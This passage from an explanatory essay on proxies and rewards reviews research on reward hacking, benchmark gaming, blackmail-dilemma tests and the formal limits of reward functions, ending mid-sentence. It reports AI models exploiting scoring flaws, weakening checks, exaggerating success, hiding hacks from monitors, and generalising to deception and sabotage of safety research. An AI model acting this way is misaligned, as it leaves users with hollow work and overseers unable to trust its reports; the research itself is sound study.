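Published audits cannot show how often proxies go badly wrong. Researchers study the systems they can get access to, often because they already suspect a problem, and an audit that finds nothing wrong attracts less attention. Companies mostly explain failures that their users have already noticed. A dozen well-documented failures could therefore turn up whether proxies go badly wrong in most systems or in very few.

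For health algorithms, there is at least some evidence of how common it was to predict cost. The Society of Actuaries evaluated ten of the most widely used algorithms, including the one that Obermeyer and colleagues audited, by how accurately they predicted cost. The same gap between cost and need could therefore affect many of them, but its size would depend on each algorithm's data and on how hospitals used the scores. To estimate how often such gaps are serious, someone would have to audit a random sample of algorithms in use, all in the same way, and few companies have offered the access this would require.

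An audit of scores also does not measure their consequences. The hospital study showed that sicker patients were missing out on places in the programme, but not how much the programme would have improved their health. Measuring that would require a trial that assigned places by lottery.

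## Experiments that train and test AI systems on a proxy

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured how far a developer can train a language model to score well with a reward model before its answers get worse. Paying people to judge the answers at every stage would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced them with a large "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the true goal.

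### Pushing a proxy too far

The researchers used the gold model to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained reward models as proxies on most of these labels. They optimised a language model against one proxy at a time and tracked its gold score, which they did not use to train it. The gold model had 6 billion parameters, or adjustable internal numbers, and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion.

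The optimisation used either reinforcement learning or a simpler method called *best-of-n*, in which the language model writes n answers to a question and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. Under both methods the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell.

For best-of-n, the gold score followed the formula

d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's ordinary ones, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The distance comes from the number of answers: d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n. The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25. An ordinary answer scores zero, and one unit is a standard deviation.

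| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance (d) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these values, choosing from 60,000 answers gives a worse result than choosing from ten. The researchers chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it still predicted the gold score well when they tested it on up to 60,000. The corresponding formula for reinforcement learning is d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls.

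The researchers mostly attribute the fall in the gold score to extremal Goodhart, since the proxy had not learned to score unfamiliar answers. Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall, because with ordinary bell-shaped noise the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but never drop.

Larger proxies and more training comparisons reduced the damage. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at about the same distance from its original behaviour. The usual penalty for drifting from that behaviour worked only like stopping early, with no better gold score at any given distance, although the researchers warn that this could depend on their settings.

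The main limitation is that the gold standard was a model. The experiment measures how far the proxy departs from the gold model, but not how far the gold model departs from what people want. Human judges may have preferred answers that only looked good, and the gold model would then have learned the same preference. The gold model and the proxies also had the same basic design, so they may have made some of the same errors. If they did, optimisation could go wrong sooner against real human judgement than the curves show.

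### A reward for sounding like a lawyer

Questions with known answers avoid this difficulty, because researchers can check accuracy directly. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small openly available model, on yes-or-no legal questions. The reward depended on the number of citations, the amount of legal jargon and the length of the answer, but not on whether the answer was right.

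On 320 test questions, training lengthened the average answer from 107 words to 193 and made citations about ten times as common. The share of questions the model answered correctly fell from 50 per cent to 7.2 per cent, far below chance, because the share of responses with a clear yes or no fell from 90 per cent to 10.9 per cent. When the model did answer, its accuracy rose from 55.6 per cent to 65.7 per cent, but the second figure is based on about 35 answers. On a smaller set of questions, its accuracy when it answered fell.

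Sahoo and Shenk describe the model as learning to abstain. They prove that under such a reward, a model that never commits to an answer can score at least as well as one that does, but this does not show that their model learned to avoid commitment. Its responses may instead have been cut off before the verdict. The instructions asked for the verdict at the end, the software stopped every response at 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the reward favoured longer responses even beyond that limit. Responses averaged 250 tokens in the second half of training, so many probably ended before the verdict. Testing the same model with a higher limit would distinguish between the two explanations, but Sahoo and Shenk leave this for later work.

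Either way, the reward crowded out the part of the job it did not cover. The experiment shows much less about legal reasoning, because it trained one small model once, and that model was barely better than chance beforehand.

Sahoo and Shenk had also designed a score to detect answers that merely looked authoritative. It depended mostly on length, and the reward was making answers longer, so the score rose almost to its maximum and no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones. An audit measure is little use if it relies on the same features as the proxy.

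### Shortcuts on automatically scored tasks

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares the three main sources of rewards now used for language models. Human judges combine many qualities into one preference and may favour a confident tone or neat formatting. AI judges are cheaper but add their own biases. Automatic checks, such as tests of a computer program or a comparison with a known answer in maths, are less affected by presentation, but they usually cover only the final result, so an invented proof can earn the same reward as a valid one if both end in the right number.

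METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports how OpenAI's o3, a leading model, behaved on automatically scored tasks in software and AI research. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, found that o3 exploited a flaw in the scoring or the set-up in 0.7 per cent of runs on a broad set of software tasks. On a smaller set of research tasks, it did so in at least 30 per cent of runs, and on one task it did so in every run.

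The research tasks let the model see exactly how the scoring worked, which may have made shortcuts easier to find. They were also harder and used different supporting software, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. METR thinks it may have missed many cases.

The model's answers suggest that misunderstanding was not always the cause. After one such run, METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan matched the user's intentions, and o3 answered "no" each time. On some other tasks, o3 consistently answered that its actions were acceptable.

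METR also varied the instructions for one task, with 20 attempts for each wording. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reproduces the results:

| Added instruction | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help research on Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

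With so few attempts, the differences between the rows could easily be due to chance. But none of the instructions brought the rate anywhere near zero.

Newer models still have the problem. Rogero, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI, collects results from several organisations. In early 2026 METR found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80 per cent of attempts on an early version of one set of programming tasks. In June it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often on its standard software tasks than any public model it had tested with the same set-up. Rogero chose these results to show a problem, so they do not give the rate in ordinary use. The company Transluce studied real coding sessions, which are closer to ordinary use, and found that models often exaggerated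 their success or weakened checks on their work. It rated nearly 2 per cent of sessions as severe cases.

### When the shortcut is easier than the work

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, on the same multi-step tasks in data processing and programming. Each task could be solved honestly but also allowed shortcuts, such as skipping a required step or using information from outside the assignment. The share of runs in which a model took a shortcut ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

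The most informative comparison is between two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that share the same initial training on text. DeepSeek-V3, which was then trained mainly to imitate examples, took shortcuts in 0.6 per cent of runs. R1-Zero, which was then trained only by reinforcement learning, took shortcuts in 13.9 per cent. This suggests that training for high scores encourages shortcuts, though their later training also differed in other ways.

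Thaman also made the honest solution harder while leaving the same shortcuts available. A successful honest run took a median of 23 actions instead of 12. All 13 models took shortcuts more often, with the rate rising from 11.8 to 19.6 per cent for o3 and from zero to 1.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Deming and colleagues found something similar in Texas, where schools reclassified weak pupils when that was an easier way to reach the threshold than teaching them.

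When Thaman restricted access to irrelevant files and checked the intermediate steps more strictly, the average rate at which models took shortcuts fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent. The models completed about as many tasks as before, so the shortcuts had not been necessary. But a more capable model may find weaknesses that nobody has thought to close.

A short test can miss this behaviour. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), five models played a series of games that contained a planted loophole. Two never used it in this experiment. The others often needed several games to find it, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again. The first use may not have caused the later ones, since some runs may have been more prone to exploit the loophole from the start. The delay in finding the loophole resembles the Kenyan trial, in which some teachers learned how the prize formula worked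 only at the first ceremony.

More training on the same reward may not help either. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests language models in simple text-based worlds with a visible reward and a hidden safety score. The models earned high rewards but low safety scores, and reinforcement learning did not correct this. They could already find a high-reward strategy quickly, so training strengthened that strategy before they had tried the safe one. In one world, a model got a high safety score only because it misunderstood the situation, so a good result on an audit measure can also be accidental.

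### When reward hacking spreads

An AI model that learns to exploit a proxy may also become dishonest in other tasks, which does not usually happen to teachers who drill pupils for a test. Rogero recounts a study that Anthropic published in November 2025, in which a model that learned to reward hack during training also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. Thaman summarises the result more cautiously, saying it occurred in some evaluations and under some conditions.

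One remedy was to tell the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable. The model still exploited the flaws, but the bad behaviour spread less to other situations. Researchers do not fully understand why this works, and Rogero notes that later studies have found gaps in the remedy. One possible explanation is that taking a shortcut with permission does not teach the model to disregard instructions. If so, the effect of the reward depends partly on whether the behaviour is understood as permitted. The same may have been true of the fine in Haifa, which parents began to treat as a price.

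Punishing reward hacking whenever a monitor detects it is riskier. METR warns that a model may then learn to hack in ways the monitor misses, because undetected hacking still earns the reward. The monitor, like Meta's viewer survey, stops being an independent check once its results affect the reward. METR suggests using the monitor to find flaws in the scoring and then fixing them.

### Training on the test or on the reasons

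Anthropic's researchers encountered a problem much like teaching to the test when they tried to improve the behaviour of Claude, the company's AI model. They had been testing models on fictional dilemmas in which an AI could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of these tests. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of reducing that figure, mostly by training the model to imitate written examples.

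| Training examples | Amount of text (million tokens) | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 0 | 22% |
| An AI behaves well in dilemmas like those in the test | 30 | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with the AI explaining its ethical reasons | 30 | 3% |
| More examples with reasons | 85 | 1% |
| An AI advises a person who faces a dilemma | 3 | About 1% |

Training on examples similar to the test could nearly eliminate misbehaviour on it, but did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate set of automated audits. The model trained on advice did best in those audits, using a fraction of the training text. In its examples, a person faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice, so the model had not been trained on the situation in the test.

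Koretz and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave pupils a test that their teachers had not prepared them for. Kutasov and colleagues also point out that once developers have trained a model on cases like the test, a good score no longer provides much reassurance, so the developers lose a way of detecting bad behaviour. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such cases, and it hardly ever resorted to blackmail in the test. But in very different situations it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, for which Anthropic used the newer methods.

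Reasons greatly improved the test score when the examples resembled the test. The advice examples differed from these in two ways, by containing careful reasoning and by covering other situations, so the table does not establish that reasons alone made the improvement carry over. The quality of the reasoning clearly mattered, because misbehaviour on the test rose to 19 per cent when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's written principles.

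Better evidence about principles comes from an experiment by Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), who trained models first on documents about how an AI should behave and then on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could adopt different values, depending on which principles the earlier documents described.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's principles and on stories about AIs that behave well. Although none of this material was about blackmail, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. The team believes Claude's earlier safety training relied too heavily on ordinary conversation, so in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned from human writing, including science fiction about dangerous machines. It behaved worse when the fictional AI had a name other than Claude.

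These findings bear on whether the habits a language model picks up from human writing can take the place of an employee's conscience. Such habits do influence behaviour that no reward covers, but some are good and some are bad, and developers can change the balance between them.

This optimism has important limits. Anthropic designed both the test and the audits, and ran most of the experiments on its small and medium-sized models. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack if its training rewarded that. Even a teacher with good principles may respond to a badly designed bonus, and a model may do the same.

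### Benchmarks as standardised tests

AI companies compare their models using *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks with agreed scoring. Like a school test, a benchmark covers only a sample of the skills that matter, and developers have reasons to raise the score. A benchmark therefore needs an audit measure too.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) built such a check into 30 programming tasks, ranging from a program of about 1,500 lines that reads a common data format to an operating-system core of about 110,000 lines. Coding agents, AI systems that write and revise software on their own, could see tests of each feature in isolation. Hidden tests then combined the features, as a real user would. For a database, the visible tests might check joining two tables and grouping results separately, while a hidden test would require both in a single query.

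Nearly all the agents came close to a perfect score on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. For Anthropic's Claude Code, the gap between the two scores was 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how the researchers organised repeated attempts. Larger programs generally had larger gaps. The largest gap was 21 points among tasks of under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those of over 25,000 lines, where a program passed every visible test and no hidden one. More rounds of revision did not reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it.

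Zhao and colleagues go too far in treating the whole gap as reward hacking. They do so because the hidden tests check only what the written instructions already require. But suppose a program's features all pass their visible tests, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of a flaw that those tests miss. A hidden test that combines five features would then succeed only 77 per cent of the time (0.95⁵), a gap of 23 points without any attempt to game the tests. One agent did produce a supposed compiler of 2,900 lines that had memorised the visible tests, much as the Texarkana contractors taught children the answers, but many of the other failures may have been honest mistakes.

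The gap is still useful without that label, because it shows how much the visible score overstates what the program can do, whatever the cause.

This ambiguity may also explain why studies disagree about whether more capable models hack more. In SpecBench, weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if part of the gap reflects poor programming. Another benchmark, ImpossibleBench, uses tasks that nobody can pass honestly, so programming skill cannot reduce cheating. Rogero reports that more capable models generally cheated more on it, except for Claude models. The coding company Cursor also found more cheating among capable models, except for OpenAI's GPT models.

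A benchmark can also fail because the answers leak. Cursor used an AI auditor to review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems. According to Rogero, the auditor judged that in 63 per cent of the successful runs the model had found an existing solution instead of working one out. If that is right, the score mostly measured the ability to search. That ability can be useful in ordinary work, but it will not help with a problem that nobody has solved, and the score doesn't distinguish it from the ability to work out a solution.

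In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat. Cheating also affects evaluators' conclusions. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol cheat, so it did not consider the model's results a robust measure of its abilities.

High scores can mislead even without reinforcement learning or leaked answers. Rogero cites a 2018 study, by John Zech and colleagues, of models trained to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays. The models had partly learned to identify which hospital took the X-ray, since pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than others. They did much worse on X-rays from unfamiliar hospitals, which served as an audit measure because the shortcut no longer worked on them.

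### Do more tools lead to more neglect?

Wang and Huang predict that an AI system will neglect unscored quality more as it gains more tools. No test of this prediction appears to have been published. They suggest giving the same model toolsets of different sizes and measuring aspects of quality that do not affect its score, but they leave the experiment to future research.

Thaman's study cannot settle the question, because every model had the same tools. It varied the number of linked tasks instead, and shortcuts became more common in longer chains, with a sharp rise at the fifth step. Thaman attributes this rise to the fifth step being the first whose result the model could not check for itself. But the fifth step also came later and involved different work, which might also explain the rise.

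SpecBench bears more directly on the reasoning behind the prediction. Zhao and colleagues argue that the interactions between a program's features multiply faster than the visible tests, and Wang and Huang make a similar argument about tools and evaluations. The SpecBench results fit this reasoning, since the gaps appeared in tests of combined features and tended to grow with program size. But program size explained only about a fifth of the variation in the gap, and a larger program is not the same as a larger set of tools.

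A convincing experiment would have to vary the number of tools during training, because the prediction is about systems that adapted to an incomplete score as they were trained. Giving a finished model forty tools instead of five might lower the quality of its work simply by confusing it. To distinguish confusion from neglect of unmeasured quality, researchers could train a second group of models with the same toolsets and a reward that also covered the aspects of quality missing from the first group's score. If only the first group got worse as the number of tools grew, that would be strong evidence for the prediction.

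### How similar are machines and employees?

METR's tasks allow an unusually direct comparison of people with models, because people also attempted them and earned more money for higher scores. METR knows of only one person who cheated in the way the models did. The comparison is not entirely fair, because people had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, which METR saw on rare occasions.

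People with more at stake are sometimes less restrained. Cheating occurred in an estimated 4 to 5 per cent of Chicago classrooms each year, while o3 reward hacked in 0.7 per cent of runs on METR's broad set of tasks, although a year in a classroom is hardly equivalent to a single run of a model. The more striking difference is how consistently a model can exploit an available shortcut. On one task o3 reward hacked every time, whereas most teachers seem not to have cheated even in Chicago's weakest schools.

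The unrewarded part of the job also fared worse in some AI experiments than in most of the school studies. In Chicago, science scores rose more slowly than maths scores, and in Kenya no unrewarded measure clearly fell. In Sahoo and Shenk's experiment, the share of correct answers fell by six sevenths. Their reward gave no weight to correctness and little else in the training encouraged it, whereas a teacher with a bonus usually has other reasons to teach well.

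Training can also change how much a model responds to the score. Rogero describes a study by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research in which a user's instructions to o3 conflicted with what the grader would reward. The system strongly favoured the grader, and did so more as training continued. In Wang and Huang's model, this would correspond to a rise in λ, the weight a machine gives to the reward. The teaching trials, by contrast, produced little evidence that bonuses weakened teachers' other motives.

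Part of the contrast may come from how strongly the researchers rewarded the proxy. In the OpenAI experiments of 2022, optimising the proxy improved the answers at first and harmed them only later. Bonuses in the teaching trials were modest, so they may have stayed within the range where rewarding a proxy still helps. Testing this would require offering bonuses of several sizes and comparing results on the rewarded test and an unrewarded one at each size, which none of those trials did.

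## Values that cannot be written as a reward

Sahoo and Shenk's legal model neglected correct answers because its reward gave them no weight. It would have been easy to add a point for each correct verdict. Other values may be harder to add, and people often say that fairness or mercy cannot be reduced to a number. They may mean any of four things, each of which calls for a different remedy.

A housing office might use a machine to reply to tenants who ask for more time to pay their rent. A value is *inexpressible* if no reward function of a given type ranks the machine's possible behaviours in the order the value requires. It is *memory-dependent* if a reward function can produce that order only when the machine keeps a record of what happened earlier. It is *unobservable* if someone can write the reward function but nobody can measure what it depends on, such as whether a tenant felt respected.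 It is *unstatable* if people recognise it when they see it but cannot write down a rule for it beforehand, as with a good excuse for paying late.

### Treating two cases alike

Suppose two tenants in the same position apply one after the other. The machine can grant a request (A) or refuse it (B). The office wants it to treat the tenants alike and does not mind which answer they get, so AA and BB should both rank above AB and BA.

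Suppose also that the machine earns a reward for each decision and that its score is the sum. Let r₁(A) be the reward for granting the first request, r₂(B) the reward for refusing the second, and so on. Then

score of AA + score of BB = r₁(A) + r₂(A) + r₁(B) + r₂(B) = score of AB + score of BA

because both sums contain the same four rewards. If AA and BB each scored higher than AB and BA, the first sum would have to be larger than the second. The sums are equal, so no such rewards exist. For example, if granting earns 3 in the first case and 1 in the second, and refusing earns 2 in both, then AA and BB each score 4 but AB scores 5. Giving later rewards less weight, as designers often do, doesn't help, because it shrinks both second-case rewards by the same factor.

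The office could still get equal treatment by giving the machine a reward of 1 for every grant. The machine would then grant both requests, but the office never chose to be that lenient, and refusing both would score lower than treating the tenants differently. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that for any single fixed, non-random way of behaving, there is a reward function that makes it the best one. They study whole rankings because training seldom finds the best behaviour in a complicated world, so the reward must also rank imperfect behaviours correctly.

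The proof assumes that the machine can tell the two tenants apart, perhaps by name or date. If it cannot, and it neither remembers nor acts at random, it will give them the same answer anyway.

The proof is modelled on an example by Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They consider rewards that depend only on the latest step, which are called Markov rewards in the technical literature and *memoryless* here. In the example, a machine faces two situations and should choose a different action in each. Two patterns of choices are acceptable, and any memoryless reward that makes both of them best also makes the unacceptable ones best. Another of their tasks is to keep moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is. A task may be a set of acceptable behaviours, a ranking of behaviours or a ranking of sequences of events. For each of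 these kinds, they prove that there is some task in some environment that no memoryless reward can express.

Abel and colleagues also give an efficient procedure that finds a suitable reward for a given task and environment, or shows that none exists. They applied it to random tasks in small artificial worlds, and in nearly every setting some tasks could not be expressed as a reward. But a random set of acceptable behaviours is unlike anything a housing office would ask for, so this result gives little idea of how often real values are inexpressible. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) restates the theorem as if every environment had an inexpressible task. That is too strong, because in an environment with only one situation, a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the others always works.

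### What memory costs

The office can reward equal treatment if the machine's description of the second case includes its first decision. The reward is then 1 if the second decision matches the first and 0 otherwise. AA and BB score 1, and AB and BA score 0, so equal treatment is memory-dependent. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) gives a similar proof for machines that carry out a series of subtasks. A reward that depends only on the current situation and action cannot make the right next subtask depend on the previous one, but a reward that also depends on the previous subtask can.

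A machine can easily remember one decision, but the number of possible histories doubles with each yes-or-no decision it has to remember. After 30 decisions there are more than a billion, far too many for a machine to learn about each from experience. The designer therefore has to choose what to record, which means knowing in advance which earlier events will matter.

Rewards that depend on past behaviour can also create loopholes. Abel and Ho describe a marathon runner whose daily goal is to beat the previous day's time. Unless the runner also minds getting slower, the best strategy is to keep slowing down and speeding up again. The housing machine might likewise refuse the first tenant because refusals are less work, then refuse everyone else to be consistent.

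The text of a conversation serves as a language model's memory, and developers often score an entire answer at once, so the reward can cover consistency within an answer. But if the developer scores each conversation separately and adds up the scores, the proof applies again. Such scoring cannot express a preference that two users in the same position get the same advice, whatever that advice is.

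### Several objectives, risk and open options

Skalse and Abate examine three kinds of task that a memoryless reward usually cannot express. The most familiar is balancing several objectives. They prove that a memoryless reward can express this task only if the balance amounts to a weighted sum. Suppose one version of the housing machine scores 10 for speed and 0 for courtesy, another scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 and 4. An office that judges a service by its worst feature prefers the third. No weighted average ranks the third version first, because it scores 4 under any weights, while at least one of the first two scores 5 or more.

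Caution about risk causes a similar difficulty. Many people would rather have 5 points for certain than an even chance of 11 points or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists represent such caution with a curve that flattens as the total grows, such as the square root. On that curve, 16 more points are worth √16 = 4 to a machine that has none, but only √25 − √9 = 2 to a machine that already has 9. The correct reward for the same event therefore depends on how many points the machine already has, which a memoryless reward ignores. Skalse and Abate prove that none of the standard formulas for caution can be turned into a memoryless reward that works for every possible sequence of events, provided that each step of delay reduces a reward's weight by no more than half.

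Their third kind, *modal* tasks, concern what a machine could do as well as what it does. A robot told to "always be able to return to the start" may obey without ever going back. A designer who knows the environment completely can express this instruction as an ordinary reward, because they can list every position from which the robot could return. But no single reward expresses it in every environment. The same difficulty applies to any value that consists in keeping options open, such as a tenant's ability to appeal.

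*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) examines objectives that discount the future at different rates. In its example, an agent either works or plays each day. A day of play is worth 0.5, and each day of delay halves that value. A day of work is worth 0.3 and loses only a tenth of its value with each day of delay.

| Plan | Value on the first day |
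|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play for one day, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The agent therefore plays today and plans to start working tomorrow. The next day it faces the same choice and puts work off again, so it ends up with the worst plan in the table. Pitis proves more generally that no memoryless method can combine objectives that discount the future at different rates if the combined preferences must obey the usual rules of rational choice, stay the same from one day to the next, and be indifferent whenever every separate objective is indifferent. This would affect a household robot that serves a patient person and an impatient one.

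The remedy requires the agent to remember only one number for each objective. After the first day it gives play a weight of 0.5 and work a weight of 0.9. Starting work immediately is then worth 2.70 and another day of play followed by work is worth 2.68, so the agent keeps to its plan. But the first day's preferences then govern all later days. Pitis considers this a strong objection over long periods, because people should not have to carry out their ancestors' wishes. He suggests letting the influence of old preferences fade.

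### When a single reward suffices

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed the *reward hypothesis*, that every goal or purpose can be understood as maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose a different hypothesis, that intelligence, including perception, language and social skill, can arise from maximising a reward. For example, a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness would need to recognise dirty forks and persuade children to make less mess. Their hypothesis could be true even if many values could not be written as a reward, since it requires only that some reward produces those abilities.

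Silver and colleagues also say that a single reward can represent trade-offs over time and aversion to risk. This is consistent with the theorems, which concern memoryless rewards, because in Silver and colleagues' framework the environment issues the reward and can take the whole history into account. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) disputes a different claim of theirs, that methods with several separate rewards are only for specialised problems.

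Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly when the hypothesis holds. They begin with four conditions on the designer's preferences, taken from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern:

- *Completeness*: for any two prospects, the designer prefers one or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: a designer who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z.
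- *Independence*: mixing X and Y with the same chance of some third prospect does not change which the designer prefers.
- *Continuity*: if Y ranks between X and Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.

If preferences meet these four conditions, a suitable reward always exists, but it may depend on everything that has happened so far. The reward for each step is the amount by which that step raises the value of the whole history. Bowling and colleagues prove that a memoryless reward exists if and only if preferences meet these four conditions and a fifth. Under the fifth condition, putting the same experience before two futures must multiply the difference in their values by a factor from 0 to 1, and that factor must be the same for every pair of futures. The shared experience can therefore shrink the difference but never reverse it.

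Equal treatment violates the fifth condition because the office prefers to give the second request the same answer it gave the first. The hypothesis therefore holds for some values but not others, and each failure can be traced to a violated condition.

Absolute prohibitions violate continuity. Suppose the housing office gives its machine a penalty of a million points for unlawfully evicting someone. A shortcut that saves one point and carries a one-in-ten-million risk of such an eviction has an expected penalty of 0.1, so the machine takes it. With a larger penalty, the machine would still accept a small enough risk. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) proves that if one outcome is so bad that no gain justifies any chance of it, and the other conditions hold, two numbers in strict order of priority can represent the preferences. The machine first minimises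 the chance of the forbidden outcome and uses the second number only to break ties.

An ordered pair uses its second number only to break exact ties in the first, and such ties are rare in practice. Almost every action carries some tiny risk, so the first number would decide nearly everything, and the machine might delay a thousand tenants to avoid an additional one-in-a-billion risk. Few defenders of rights want that. For a fixed list of options, a large enough penalty produces the same ranking as the ordered pair. The pair is most useful when the designer does not know how much the machine could gain on the second number by doing worse on the first.

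*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) goes further and proves that any chosen set of non-random behaviours can be picked out by some set of several memoryless rewards. But Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compare 17 ways of specifying an objective in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, and argue that none is both highly expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques.

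### Options that are neither better, worse nor equal

The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that two options can be *on a par*, meaning that neither is better but they are not equally good either. Suppose a student thinks a career in law is neither better nor worse than one in music. If the two were equal, an extra £100 a year for lawyers would make law the better choice, but it would make no difference to most people in this position.

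No reward function can reproduce this pattern. If law and music have the same score, law with a slightly higher salary must score higher than music, and if their scores differ, one career was already better. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis must reject incomparable goals. Adding memory or improving measurement would not help, because the condition that fails is completeness.

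One reply is that the student does not know which career is better, or that "better" is too vague to settle the matter. Another is to give up completeness and use several scoring functions, counting one option as better only if all of them agree. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, objects that a machine must eventually pick one option, so it has to use a hidden weighting, choose arbitrarily or ask a person. That is true, but if neither career is better, an arbitrary choice is not a mistake. The student may still reasonably object to a machine making it.

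Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton argue more broadly in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that preferences leave out much of what people's values mean to them, and that rational choice theory doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable. Two officials may prefer the same letter to a tenant, one because it is honest and the other because it will prevent an appeal. A reward model trained on their choices receives the same data from both. A good doctor doesn't prescribe whatever a patient prefers, and the paper proposes that AI systems similarly follow standards suited to their social role, which the people affected would negotiate.

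Developers can reply that they may ask for reasons as well as choices, and that a standard for doctors still has to favour some actions over others. If they train the machine by scoring how well it meets the standard, that score is also a reward. The proposal then changes whose judgement determines the reward, and on what grounds, but developers still need a reward.

### When people disagree

Suppose three officials rank three draft letters from best to worst. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No reward model can match all three majorities, because it would have to score A above B, B above C and C above A. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) makes the same point about pooled human judgements, and adds that even a model that can distinguish every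 answer from every other cannot fit such a cycle. The usual formula for reward models fits these rankings best when all three letters have the same score, so the scores are the same whether the officials disagree strongly or are indifferent.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. He considered methods that combine individual rankings of three or more options into one group ranking. No such method can always give a consistent result, respect unanimous preferences, rank each pair of options only by how people rank that pair, and avoid making one person a dictator.

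Arrow's theorem assumes that the method uses only rankings. If strength of preference can be compared between people, their preferences can be combined in a weighted sum. John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that if each person and the group satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and the group is indifferent whenever everyone in it is, then the group's values must be a weighted sum of the individuals' values. Somebody still has to choose the weights, and a record of which letter each official preferred does not contain them.

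Current methods can fail even where people agree. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) treats the training of a reward model as a kind of election. It proves that if the developer limits how complicated the reward function can be, the standard formula does not guarantee a model that follows a unanimous preference. However generous the limit, an example with three voters is enough to prove this.

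### Value capture

A simplified measure can also change what people want. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls this *value capture* in a 2024 paper of that name. People with rich and subtle values enter a setting that offers simpler, usually numerical versions, and these replace the originals. Someone who starts walking for health and pleasure may end up caring about the number on a step counter. Nguyen objects that such people stop adapting their values to their own lives and accept a version that an institution designed for its own purposes.

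Value capture differs from motivation crowding, in which a reward weakens a person's reasons for helping. Someone whose values have been captured may still care intensely, but about the number. Value capture also threatens audits, because if teachers, parents and officials all come to think of education as test scores, nobody will see a reason to pay for a second test to check the first.

Neth agrees that something goes wrong in such cases but finds it unclear exactly what, since people may still make better decisions with a proxy than without one. A step counter may also lead someone to take up walking and later enjoy it for its own sake. To find out how often capture happens, researchers would have to ask people what they value before a measure is introduced and again some years later.

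### The specification trap

Spizzirri argues that no formal statement of human values can by itself keep an increasingly capable machine faithful to them in new situations. This applies equally to a reward function, a list of written principles and a model learned from people's choices. Spizzirri calls the difficulty the *specification trap* and derives it from three claims:

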